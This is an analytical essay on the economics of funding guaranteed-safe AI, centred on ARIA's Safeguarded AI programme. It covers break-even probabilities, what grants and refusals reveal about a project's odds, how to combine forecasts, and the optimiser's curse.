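Insurance could make guarantees financially worthwhile without any new law, although the case for this is still mostly theoretical. Suppose an insurer expects a hospital's AI agent to cause £2 million of claims a year by leaking records, and a verified container would reduce this to £500,000. The hospital could save up to £1.5 million a year in premiums, so a proof that costs £3 million would pay for itself in two years. Insurance works for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to compensate. It fails for the catastrophes that define level 4, because no insurer could pay the claims, so a developer's premium wouldn't reflect the risk.

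Cybersecurity provides much better evidence of demand. In December 2025, Willison (2025) highlighted computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream programming. AI-written code needs stronger checks, and AI makes the difficult verification languages easier to use. Google DeepMind has since used AI agents to prove several security properties of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The agents found no new flaws, but the system correctly identified known faults in older versions.

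The project also shows how far this kind of adoption has to go. It covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and it went faster because Signal's developers had already done some verification work. People still reviewed the key stages. DeepMind did the work for free and didn't disclose what it cost, so it is unclear whether a customer would have paid for it.

Proofs also have to compete with finding and repairing flaws, which AI is making easier. In two British government pilots, AI helped to find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities. In the speech that The Tribune covered, Narayan said the government's monitoring service has cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. An organisation that can repair its software within about a week may see little reason to pay for a proof, even though repairs don't address flaws that nobody has found.

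AI companies are potential customers, since they need to stop rivals from stealing their models and keep agents from escaping. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that containing a superintelligence is the easy part, because competition and espionage already push the companies towards the necessary security. His plan also requires that only results with a proof leave the container, which is much more expensive. A company that accepted this rule while its competitors didn't would lose most of its market, and its need for security gives it no reason to accept the rule.

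## What funding decisions imply about the odds

A large grant for guaranteed-safe AI is only weak evidence that the funder thinks it is likely to work. If outsiders know what the funder thinks success would be worth, they can work out the lowest chance of success that would justify the grant, but the funder's own estimate could be anywhere above that figure.

### The lowest odds that justify £59 million

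Suppose a grant costs C, success is worth V, and the project has no chance without the grant. On average, the grant at least pays for itself when the chance of success p satisfies

p × V ≥ C, or p ≥ C / V.

The ratio C / V is the break-even probability for a funder whose best alternative is to keep the money.

ARIA's programme costs £59 million. Dalrymple looked for applications that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year at full scale, and Ammann kept that target in 2026. One application worth £300 million a year for ten years would bring £3 billion, so the programme would break even if its chance of success were 59 / 3,000, or about 2%. If success were worth £10 billion, the break-even chance would be about 0.6%. A funder who thought the chance was 3% and one who thought it was 60% could both have approved this budget.

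The 2% figure depends on several assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Success brings £3 billion, undiscounted | 2.0% |
| Success brings £10 billion | 0.6% |
| The first £300 million arrives in six years, and the funder discounts at 3.5% a year | 2.8% |
| Other people must spend £1 billion to deploy the application | 3.0% |
| The best alternative grant returns £5 for every £1 | 9.8% |
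| The work yields £40 million of useful tools even if the application fails | 0.6% |

The fifth row makes the biggest difference. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, revisited where to set the bar for recommending a grant. The bar depends on what else the money could do. A funder with excellent alternatives needs much better odds than one with poor ones, so the same grant is stronger evidence of good odds when it comes from the first funder.

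The last row has the opposite effect. If the tools alone were worth £59 million, the programme would be worth funding even with no chance of a successful application, so the budget would not be evidence about the odds.

All the rows concern one successful application (success level 2). A funder who hopes to reduce catastrophic risk might value level 4 at £1 trillion, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.006%. Such a funder could agree with nearly everything the programme's critics say and still support it.

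### What ARIA's leaders expect

ARIA's tolerance of failure comes from the law that created it. Section 3 of the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) allows the agency to give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure". The government's notes to the Act describe a July 2020 plan to invest £800 million in a new funding body. By September 2025, ARIA had £1 billion to spend over five years and had committed roughly £450 million to research programmes, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about 6% of the five-year budget.

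In November 2024, when ARIA had seven programmes including Safeguarded AI, its chair, Matt Clifford, said the agency would be "comfortable if all but one of these early programmes fail" to achieve their stated objectives. He added that he would be surprised if more than one succeeded. Both remarks are in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024).

The second remark can be turned into a rough probability. If each of the seven programmes independently has a chance p of success, the chance that two or more succeed is

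1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶.

If Clifford would be surprised by anything with less than a 10% chance, p is at most about 8%. If his threshold is 25%, p could be as high as 14%. Treating the programmes as independent is more reasonable than it was for the steps of a single plan, because the programmes cover subjects as different as synthetic plants, brain implants and climate forecasting.

Even these figures are averages, and Clifford didn't say whether he thought Safeguarded AI's odds were better or worse than the others'. He also had a reason to keep expectations low, since he considers it part of his job to protect ARIA's appetite for risk from the temptation of quick wins. He was speaking in 2024, when the programme's objective was far more ambitious, so his odds are probably too pessimistic for Ammann's narrower goal of a few credible demonstrations by late 2027.

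His remark is still better evidence than the budget, because it suggests an upper limit for the average programme, while the budget is consistent with any estimate above about 2%.

ARIA doesn't require a minimum chance of success when it approves a programme. Ilan Gur, its first chief executive, told the Lords committee that ARIA applies four criteria:

- Success would have a reasonable chance of being transformative.
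- The programme differs from what others already fund.
- Its goals are clear enough for applicants to understand.
- Its design is responsible in its regulation, governance and ethics.

The first criterion involves a probability, but one that is conditional on success. In terms of the four success levels, it is closer to the chance that something larger follows from a working demonstration than to the chance of achieving the demonstration itself. Gur worried mainly that a new programme might lack ambition, rather than that it might miss its objectives.

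Under a further test that Clifford described to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, ARIA should fund a programme only if its success would justify the agency's existence even if every other programme failed. If that means a benefit of at least £1 billion, to match the agency's budget, then success would be valuable enough that the break-even probability for Safeguarded AI is at most 5.9%.

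### Hits-based giving

Some private philanthropists reason the same way. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy was willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a few enormous successes make up for it. At a research event the following year (Open Philanthropy, 2017), he compared the approach to venture capital, in which an investor might make ten bets and be content if nearly all failed.

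This essay is often in the background of debates about speculative research, but it doesn't set a minimum probability of success. A funder who follows it considers only the probability of success multiplied by the value of success, and so could support a project with a 9% chance, or one with a 0.1% chance if the payoff is large enough. Outsiders can learn something about that product from a grant, but they have to guess the probability and the value.

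Open Philanthropy's earlier method would have been more informative about the odds. When it was still called GiveWell Labs, it listed "upside" and "high likelihood of success" as separate criteria and discussed the trade-off between them. If a funder requires a high likelihood of success as well as a large upside, its grants are real evidence that it thinks the work will succeed, but ARIA has no such rule.

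Hits-based giving also makes it hard to learn from failure. A funder who makes ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing all ten fail. It would need 22 such bets for a 90% chance of at least one success. Gur told the Commons committee that ARIA would probably need at least a dozen areas of research in its first decade, and perhaps as many as 20. Failure of Safeguarded AI would therefore be very weak evidence that ARIA misjudged the programme's odds, and success wouldn't show that the odds were good.

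### Paying to find out

A funder may also give money to learn what the odds are. Open Philanthropy calls this "giving to learn" and argues that funders sometimes have to make grants to discover what opportunities exist.

A calculation shows how low the odds can be for such a grant. Suppose a funder could spend £200 million to install guaranteed controllers across a national grid, which would bring £3 billion if the method works and nothing if it doesn't. The break-even probability is 6.7%, so a funder who puts the chance at 5% would refuse. But suppose a £5 million pilot would settle whether the method works. There is a 5% chance that it does, and the funder would then gain £2.8 billion from the full project. The pilot is worth

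0.05 × £2,800 million − £5 million = £135 million.

The pilot is worth funding at any chance above 5 / 2,800, or about 0.2%. A real pilot would be less conclusive, because a world model that holds for one region and one mild winter may fail elsewhere. The minimum chance needed to justify funding it would therefore be higher, but could still be far below the minimum for the full project.

ARIA's cybersecurity grants look much more like the pilot. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says ARIA intends to find out whether AI-enabled formal methods can secure critical industrial software at a useful speed and scale. ARIA offered £20 million and has since chosen eight projects, which receive an average of £2.75 million each. New teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million by 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

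The tooling grants are harder to interpret. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams of software developers, according to a separate notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. A team can finish a tool for writing and checking world models even if no one ever builds an adequate model of a hospital. The tool may be very likely to be finished, but a grant for it shows little about what people will manage to do with it.

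Much the same applies to the theory. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, on subjects from string diagrams to neural network verification, which all contribute to a single dissertation-length definition of the languages the programme will use. The number of approaches suggests that nobody knew in advance which one would supply the missing pieces. That is a good reason to fund many of them, but it doesn't mean that the researchers on all 22 projects expect guaranteed-safe AI to succeed, since a mathematician can accept money to study string diagrams without having any opinion about superintelligence.

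Being able to stop early lowers the break-even probability further. Gur told the Lords committee that ARIA would certainly discontinue some projects once they clearly couldn't reach their targets. If ARIA could recognise a failing programme after spending £30 million and save the rest, the break-even probability for the £3 billion application would fall from 2% to about 1%.

### Why a funder might refuse

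A funder's refusal is often even weaker evidence of bad odds than a grant is of good odds, because one common reason to refuse is that someone else is already funding the work.

Suppose two funders are each considering a £10 million grant, and success is worth £3 billion. The first thinks an approach has a 30% chance of success with its existing funding and a 30.1% chance with the grant. The grant would add £3 million of expected value, so the funder refuses. The second thinks a neglected approach has no chance without the grant and a 1% chance with it. That grant would add £30 million of expected value, so the funder pays. The first funder is 30 times as confident of success as the second, but both base their decisions on the marginal probability gain, meaning how much the grant raises the chance of success.

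The list of topics in a call for research proposals is an unreliable guide to how likely the funder thinks an approach is to succeed. If a foundation such as Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy, leaves guaranteed-safe AI out of a call, it may consider the approach hopeless, or it may see less need to fund it because ARIA is spending £59 million on it.

Dalrymple wrote in his original thesis that the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, focuses on technical work that directly informs policy, while ARIA funds fundamental research that might open new options in 3 to 10 years. If the institute put its grant money into other kinds of alignment research, this deliberate division of labour would be enough to explain it.

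A complete lack of funding can still be informative about the odds of success. Dalrymple observed in 2024 that very little research was going into quantitative safety guarantees, and he attributed this to a common belief that they were impossible or impracticable. He treated this as a reason for ARIA to step in, but it is also evidence that many informed people had looked at the idea and put its chances very low, or thought it would take too long. Both readings are sound, so a funder looking at a neglected field has to decide how much of the neglect comes from considered judgement.

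The second reason to refuse funding is a lack of suitable teams. One open question in Dalrymple's thesis was whether the programme would attract strong enough participants to the UK for its machine-learning work. In its current cybersecurity call, ARIA seeks teams likely to combine security engineering, formal methods and AI-assisted work, which is a rare mixture. If ARIA makes no awards in a quarterly round, which it says is possible, the reason may simply be that suitable people were unavailable.

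Yet a shortage of teams sometimes lowers the odds of success. If only a few hundred people in the world can do the work, and most have better offers, a method may fail for lack of labour even though nothing in mathematics rules it out. An empty funding round should therefore slightly lower a forecaster's estimate that guaranteed-safe AI *will* work by 2030, but not the estimate that it *could* work.

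Funders also differ in how they value partial results. ARIA's programme on AI hardware aims to cut the cost and energy use of computing to a thousandth. A member of the Lords committee asked what would happen if a project could only reach a hundredth. Gur replied that ARIA would probably stop or redirect the project if the smaller reduction wouldn't change what companies are willing to invest in. Most engineers would consider a hundredfold improvement a great success. A safety programme could end in the same way, with a controller that works but doesn't change how anyone deploys AI.

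The explanatory notes to the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* give more credit to partial results and say that even failures should produce value, for example when scientists pursuing an impossible goal come across another promising technology. The pharmaceutical supply-chain team in Safeguarded AI has already interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of models. This work may be useful to the industry even if a guaranteed controller is never used to manage drug shipments.

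### Two changes of plan at ARIA

The most prominent refusal to fund work in this field is ARIA's cancellation of the £18 million machine-learning phase. AI companies were expected to do much of the same work, so the grant would have added less to the chance of success than before, even though that chance had, if anything, risen.

ARIA also made a less well-known but more informative decision to drop the planned second phase of its cyber-physical applications, which would have paid teams to put guaranteed systems into real settings such as power grids. The original purpose was to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA, rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Once people can get such AI openly, a safer way of offering it does much less to reduce the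 risk.

This decision is evidence about success level 4, because ARIA abandoned one of the routes to it and explained why. It provides almost no evidence about whether a grid controller can have a valid proof, but it makes level 2 less likely in the next few years, since a large potential funder has stopped paying for the deployments that level 2 requires. ARIA let the existing first-phase projects finish and said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. An extension on those terms would be better evidence about a team's work than its original grant.

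### One enthusiast among many funders

Grants are public and refusals usually aren't, which makes any promising idea look better supported than it is. Suppose a project has a 3% chance of success and the break-even probability is 5%, so nobody should fund it. Each potential funder misjudges the chance by a factor of three and is equally likely to estimate 1% or 9%, so each has a 50% chance of funding the project. With ten independent funders, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. An outsider who sees a grant but not the refusals will overestimate the odds.

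ARIA's structure is meant to increase this effect. Gur told the Commons committee that he didn't want committees to make ARIA's decisions, because they would become cautious and reduce the variety of research. Instead, a programme director develops an idea, publishes it for comment and seeks internal approval. Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI and also wrote the plan behind it, so ARIA's support is largely his own judgement, checked by colleagues. A forecaster who treats "Dalrymple thinks it is feasible" and "ARIA has funded it" as independent evidence is counting much of the same evidence twice.

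What a grant implies about the odds also depends on how closely the funder examined the project. In *Stay bold, ARIA*, Gur recalls that the agency's first call for small exploratory projects asked for three-page applications and promised a decision within three weeks. A grant made on that basis is weak evidence that the funder expected the project to succeed. For a full programme, he told the Commons committee, directors spend hundreds of hours choosing the projects.

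### Decisions that carry more information

How much a decision reveals depends on how differently the funder would have acted if the odds had been different. Bayes' rule expresses this as

new odds = old odds × P(decision if the method will work) / P(decision if it won't).

Suppose an outsider gives a method a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. A funder who likes risky ideas would make a first grant to 90% of methods that will work and 60% of those that won't. The ratio of those rates is 1.5, and multiplying the odds by it raises the outsider's estimate only to 14%. Now suppose the outsider, again starting at 10%, sees a funder renew its support after two years of tests. If that funder would renew 80% of methods that will work and only 10% of those that won't, the ratio is 8 and the estimate rises to 47%. These figures are invented, but the difference is realistic because the second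 funder has seen test results rather than just a proposal.

ARIA makes decisions of this kind every quarter, when its directors rate each project red, amber or green according to whether it is still on track and performing as expected. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs the AI hardware programme, concluded within six months that two of his projects weren't what he had expected, and ARIA moved to shut them down. Such ratings for the eight cybersecurity projects would be far more useful to a forecaster than their combined budget of £22 million, but outsiders can't demand them because ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law.

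A project's closure can be evidence for or against eventual success, depending on why it closed. If ARIA ended a project because the red team broke a property that the team had proved, the closure would be strong evidence that the project's model or specification was wrong. If ARIA ended it because a new AI model could do the same work in a week, the closure would suggest that the work had become easier and success more likely.

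The best evidence will probably be whether anyone other than ARIA funds the work. Clifford, who spent years as a start-up investor, told the Commons committee that he would count a programme as a failure if it still depended on ARIA after three to five years and nobody else was willing to take it on. Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027. If a grid operator or a software company then pays to keep developing the tools, it will have seen how well they work on its own systems, and it will have little reason to accept a 90% chance of losing its money. Even that would mainly be evidence about levels 1 and 2, since the purchase can pay off for either buyer before guarantees cover most AI work.

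## How funding rankings change with the odds

A funder who has estimated the probability that guaranteed-safe AI will work still has to ask whether another safety agenda would do more good with the same money. The answer sometimes depends on that probability, but it is often the same even for two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### Expected value per pound

Suppose a project costs C. It has a chance p of full success, which is worth F, and a chance q of producing something less ambitious but still useful, worth T. Its expected value per pound is

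(p × F + q × T) / C.

Full success can mean any of the four levels, as long as p and F refer to the same one. The lesser result might be a set of verification tools that programmers use even if nobody ever guarantees the safety of an AI system. F should exclude the value of those tools, or the formula will count it twice.

If a rival agenda yields r per pound, guaranteed-safe AI ranks above it when

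p > (r × C − q × T) / F.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability against that rival. It differs from the simple ratio of cost to value because it includes the value of the tools and compares the project with another agenda instead of with keeping the money.

In an invented example, two agendas each need £10 million. Guaranteed-safe AI has a probability p of full success, which would be worth 100 units. It also has a 60% chance of producing tools worth 5 units, whether or not it fully succeeds. Its expected value is therefore 100p + 3 units. The rival's is 6 units, so guaranteed-safe AI ranks higher when p is above 3%.

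| Chance of full success | Value if the tools are worth 5 | Value if the tools are worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 (ranks first) | 26 (ranks first) |
| 3% | 6 (tie) | 9 (ranks first) |
| 1% | 4 (ranks second) | 7 (ranks first) |
| 0.1% | 3.1 (ranks second) | 6.1 (ranks first) |

If the tools are worth 5 units, a funder who estimates a 20% chance of success ranks guaranteed-safe AI above the rival agenda, while one who estimates 1% ranks it below. Funders who estimate 1% and 0.1% differ by a factor of ten, but both prefer the rival, so they can agree on the grant without settling their disagreement. If the tools are worth 10 units, they match the rival's value on their own, so guaranteed-safe AI never ranks below it, whatever the chance of success. A funder would then learn more from checking whether anyone will use the tools than from another estimate of that chance.

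A tenfold disagreement therefore changes the ranking only when the break-even probability lies between the two estimates. The break-even probability depends on the other numbers. If full success were worth 1,000 units, it would fall to 0.3%. The funders at 20% and 1% would then both prefer guaranteed-safe AI, while the funder at 0.1% would prefer the rival. If guaranteed-safe AI cost twice as much as the rival, the break-even probability would rise to 9%. Two people who accept every technical claim about guaranteed-safe AI can still rank it differently because one worries more about catastrophe.

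### What a grant adds

So far the calculation has credited the grant with everything the project achieves, but a funder should count only the marginal probability gain. If Δ stands for the change that the grant makes, the value per pound becomes

(Δp × F + Δq × T) / C,

and the funder has to judge the rival in the same way.

If AI companies would build the tools anyway, as Dalrymple expected of much of the work that ARIA cancelled, Δq is zero, so the grant gets no credit for them, however valuable they are. The grant would then have to raise the chance of full success by 6 percentage points to match the rival.

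Diminishing returns can make a project that is likely to succeed a poor choice for a grant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every £10 million closes half of the gap between an agenda's present chance of success and its ceiling, the highest chance that funding could achieve. One agenda has a ceiling of 60% and has already received £60 million, so its chance is about 59%, and another £10 million adds less than half a percentage point. A second agenda has a ceiling of 10% and has received nothing, so its first £10 million adds 5 points. If success in either agenda is worth 100 units, the expected value of a £10 million grant is about 0.5 units for the first agenda and 5 units for the second.

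The second agenda loses this advantage by its fifth grant. Its second, third and fourth grants add 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 points, but its fifth adds 0.3, which is less than the first agenda would gain from the same money. A funder with £100 million should therefore split it between the two agendas.

Some parts of guaranteed-safe AI may produce little until they have most of the money they need. If auditing a world model costs billions, a tenth of an audit may be worth very little, because a proof relies on every part of the model it uses. A £10 million grant could still help, mainly by making someone more likely to pay for the rest.

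The overall chance of success limits how much a grant can add to it. Someone who believes that guaranteed-safe AI would have a 0.1% chance even with unlimited money must think that no grant could raise the chance by more than 0.1 percentage points, or 0.1 units in the example. A high chance leaves room for a large gain but doesn't guarantee one. Very low estimates are therefore more useful to a funder than high ones, provided that the person giving them assumed unlimited money.

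### Published cost-effectiveness models

No published model seems to compare the cost-effectiveness of guaranteed-safe AI with that of other safety agendas, so there is no ranking to test against different odds. The closest is a Global Priorities Project proposal, hosted on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, to model what extra resources achieve in AI safety, allowing for diminishing returns. The best kind of work would depend on when human-level AI arrives, how it works, and whether something better soon replaces it. Direct work on safety problems looks better if human-level AI arrives soon, while theory and capacity-building look better if it arrives late.

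In a model like this, the chance of success is not a single number. Suppose guaranteed-safe AI has a 6% chance of full success if dangerous AI arrives late and a 0.5% chance if it arrives soon. If w is the chance that it arrives late, the overall chance is

6% × w + 0.5% × (1 − w),

which passes the 3% break-even point when w is above about 45%. Two funders could then agree about the science and disagree about the grant because they expect different deadlines.

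Some other published models compare ways of bringing people into safety research by the years of research that each pound produces. But a funder can pay for many years of research on an agenda that never works. Ranking agendas with such a model would also require an estimate of what a year of work on each one achieves, which is the number in dispute.

### Combining 20% with 0.1%

A funder who gets a 20% probability of success from one adviser and 0.1% from another has to combine them. The simplest way is the arithmetic average, which is about 10%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the two estimates become 0.25 and about 0.001. The square root of their product is about 0.0158, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%.

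In the worked example, the break-even probability is 3%. Given the same advice, guaranteed-safe AI ranks first under the arithmetic average, while the rival ranks first under the geometric mean.

The best argument for the arithmetic average is that it gives the right answer when one adviser is right and the funder doesn't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not on odds. Guaranteed-safe AI is worth 23 units if the supporter is right and 3.1 if the doubter is right. A funder who thinks each equally likely to be right should value it at 13 units, which is also what the formula gives for a probability of 10%. Wrongly choosing the rival would also forgo much more (17 units, if the supporter is right) than wrongly choosing guaranteed-safe AI (2.9 units, if the doubter is right).

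The same post points out that the geometric method can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives 32.5% for every outcome, which totals only 97.5%. A commenter replied that one can scale the figures up to total 100%. The post's author answered that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

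The case for the geometric method rests mostly on its record. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a scoring rule, which awards points based on the probability someone gave to what happened. A commenter on the same post reported that, on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, both the median and the average of log odds (another name for the geometric method) consistently beat the average of probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) prefers log odds for combining repeated forecasts by an AI system, and describes the reason as "empirical, not formal". If four runs say 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the arithmetic average drops by 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by only 4.

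*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which uses data from forecasting tournaments, also found that the median generally did better than the mean. This doesn't help a funder with two advisers, though, because the median of two numbers is their mean.

The methods also differ in how they treat extreme estimates. If the doubter said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic average would stay at 10%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. Supporters of the geometric method think a well-informed person's confidence should affect the result. Critics reply that one careless adviser can then lower the result without limit. But a single high estimate can raise the arithmetic average too much. A commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in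 100, which would make a very bad ticket seem worth buying.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, explain why both methods can seem natural by matching each scoring rule that rewards honesty with its own way of combining forecasts. The logarithmic rule goes with the geometric method, and the quadratic rule goes with the arithmetic average. If an unlikely event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% score −4.6 and −6.9 under the logarithmic rule, but −0.96 and −1.00 under the quadratic rule. Choosing between the rules therefore means deciding how different 1% and 0.1% are. The funder in the example is much closer to the quadratic view, because the two probabilities give 4 units and 3.1 units, both well short of the rival's 6.

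Neither method is right if the advisers have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of two experts who start at 50% and each move to two thirds. If they saw the same evidence, the combined estimate should stay at two thirds. If each saw something independent, the evidence adds up and the answer is 80%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general formula for independent evidence and a shared starting probability π:

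combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) / π.

The estimates of 20% and 0.1% would combine to 2.4% with a starting point of 1%, and to 0.025% with a starting point of 50%. But people who argue about guaranteed-safe AI have mostly read the same papers and disagree about how to interpret them, so this way of combining estimates probably doesn't apply.

The arithmetic average seems better to me for this decision. Much of the disagreement is about the world model, and one side may be right about it. A forecaster also doesn't need more information than the others to reach an estimate of 0.1%, since multiplying five moderate doubts together is enough. The geometric method has a better record on forecasting platforms, but the questions there are mostly about events where forecasters each have different evidence, and the scores don't measure the value of a grant.

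The weights matter at least as much as the method. In the example, the funder should choose guaranteed-safe AI if the supporter's estimate gets a weight of at least 15% with the arithmetic average, or at least 62% with the geometric method. The choice of method changes the decision only when the weight falls between those figures.

### The optimiser's curse

Ranking options by estimated value introduces a bias that combining the estimates doesn't remove. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. If the options are equally good, the highest of three estimates exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (the usual measure of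 spread), and the highest of 30 by about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The optimiser's curse inflates the rankings of speculative projects, because their estimates have more room for error. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 well-understood projects and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it over the well-understood project with the highest estimate was a mistake about 70% of the time. On average, an evaluator who ignored the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

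Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning the value that the funder would have expected before studying the project:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

In the simulation, α is 0.8 for the well-understood projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With this correction, the evaluator chose a well-understood project 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

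The same factors can change the ranking in the worked example. Suppose guaranteed-safe AI is speculative, the rival is well understood, and the funder accepts the supporter's 20%. The unadjusted values are 23 for guaranteed-safe AI and 6 for the rival. With a prior of 5 units for any safety agenda, they become 8.6 and 5.8, so guaranteed-safe AI still leads, but by much less. With a prior of zero, they become 4.6 and 4.8, and the rival ranks slightly higher. The break-even probability rises from 3% to 6% with the prior of 5 and to 21% with the prior of zero. Choosing the prior may therefore deserve more of a funder's effort than estimating p.

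titotal concedes that nobody knows the spreads, because an evaluator never sees the true effects and can't easily separate them from the errors. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such spreads from a whole group of options at once. It works best with many options and some known outcomes, but AI safety has few agendas and hardly any known outcomes.

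A large α may also be correct for a speculative agenda. The formula uses the ratio of the two spreads, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a heavy discount. If safety agendas differ enormously in value, with most achieving nothing and one preventing a catastrophe, a high estimate deserves more trust than it would in a field where agendas work about equally well. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If guaranteed-safe AI and its rival both depend on how fast AI improves, a mistake about that speed will shift both estimates in the same direction and may leave their order unchanged.

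The funder also has to avoid correcting an estimate twice. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse, but it multiplies the benefits found in a study of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. titotal thinks adding a full correction on top of that would be a mistake. Similarly, someone who began with the record of past verification projects and adjusted it for the details of guaranteed-safe AI has already moved the estimate towards a prior, while someone who used only the technical steps has not.

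### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The break-even chance falls toward zero as the value assigned to success rises. If full success is worth 30 million units instead of 100, guaranteed-safe AI beats the rival at any chance above one in ten million. Many people think something has gone wrong by this point. The funder's choice now depends almost entirely on who describes the largest possible gain, and hardly at all on evidence that the method works.

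This conclusion is surprisingly hard to reject without accepting another strange one. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas start from a sure thing and consider a series of trades that each slightly lower the chance of winning but make the prize vastly better. If every trade cuts the chance by 1%, each one looks like a good deal, but after 1,000 trades the chance is about one in 23,000. Someone who accepts them all is "reckless" and will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. Refusing at some point is "timid", because it means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

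Francis illustrates both kinds of mistake with examples from ordinary life in a *Summary* of the paper. One person is so afraid of traffic that they stay at home and run out of toilet paper. Another borrows £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because tomorrow's lottery ticket might win.

A funder could treat very small probabilities as zero. This protects against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. However, Petra Kosonen argues that such discounting doesn't defeat the case for trying to improve the far future, according to a *Summary* of Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities. Any choice of cut-off also looks arbitrary. If the funder sets it at one in 10,000, a project just above the line may receive millions of pounds while one just below it receives nothing.

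Shrinkage is a less arbitrary reply, because very large estimates usually come with large errors. Suppose true values have a spread of 10 units around a prior of zero, and the error in each estimate is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 10 units shrinks to 5, an estimate of 100 shrinks to 1, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 0.1. Beyond a certain point, claiming a larger gain makes a project look worse. This holds only if true values follow a bell curve. If a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest, large estimates shrink less and the problem returns.

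A funder has little reason to dismiss an agenda just because its chance of success is 1%. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The case for ignoring small probabilities is stronger for a single grant, which might raise the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Even then, the decision can depend on whether the funder assesses grants separately or together. Twenty such grants would together add a full percentage point. A funder who ignores any gain below 0.1 points would refuse all twenty if it assessed them one at a time, but would have to consider them as a single programme.
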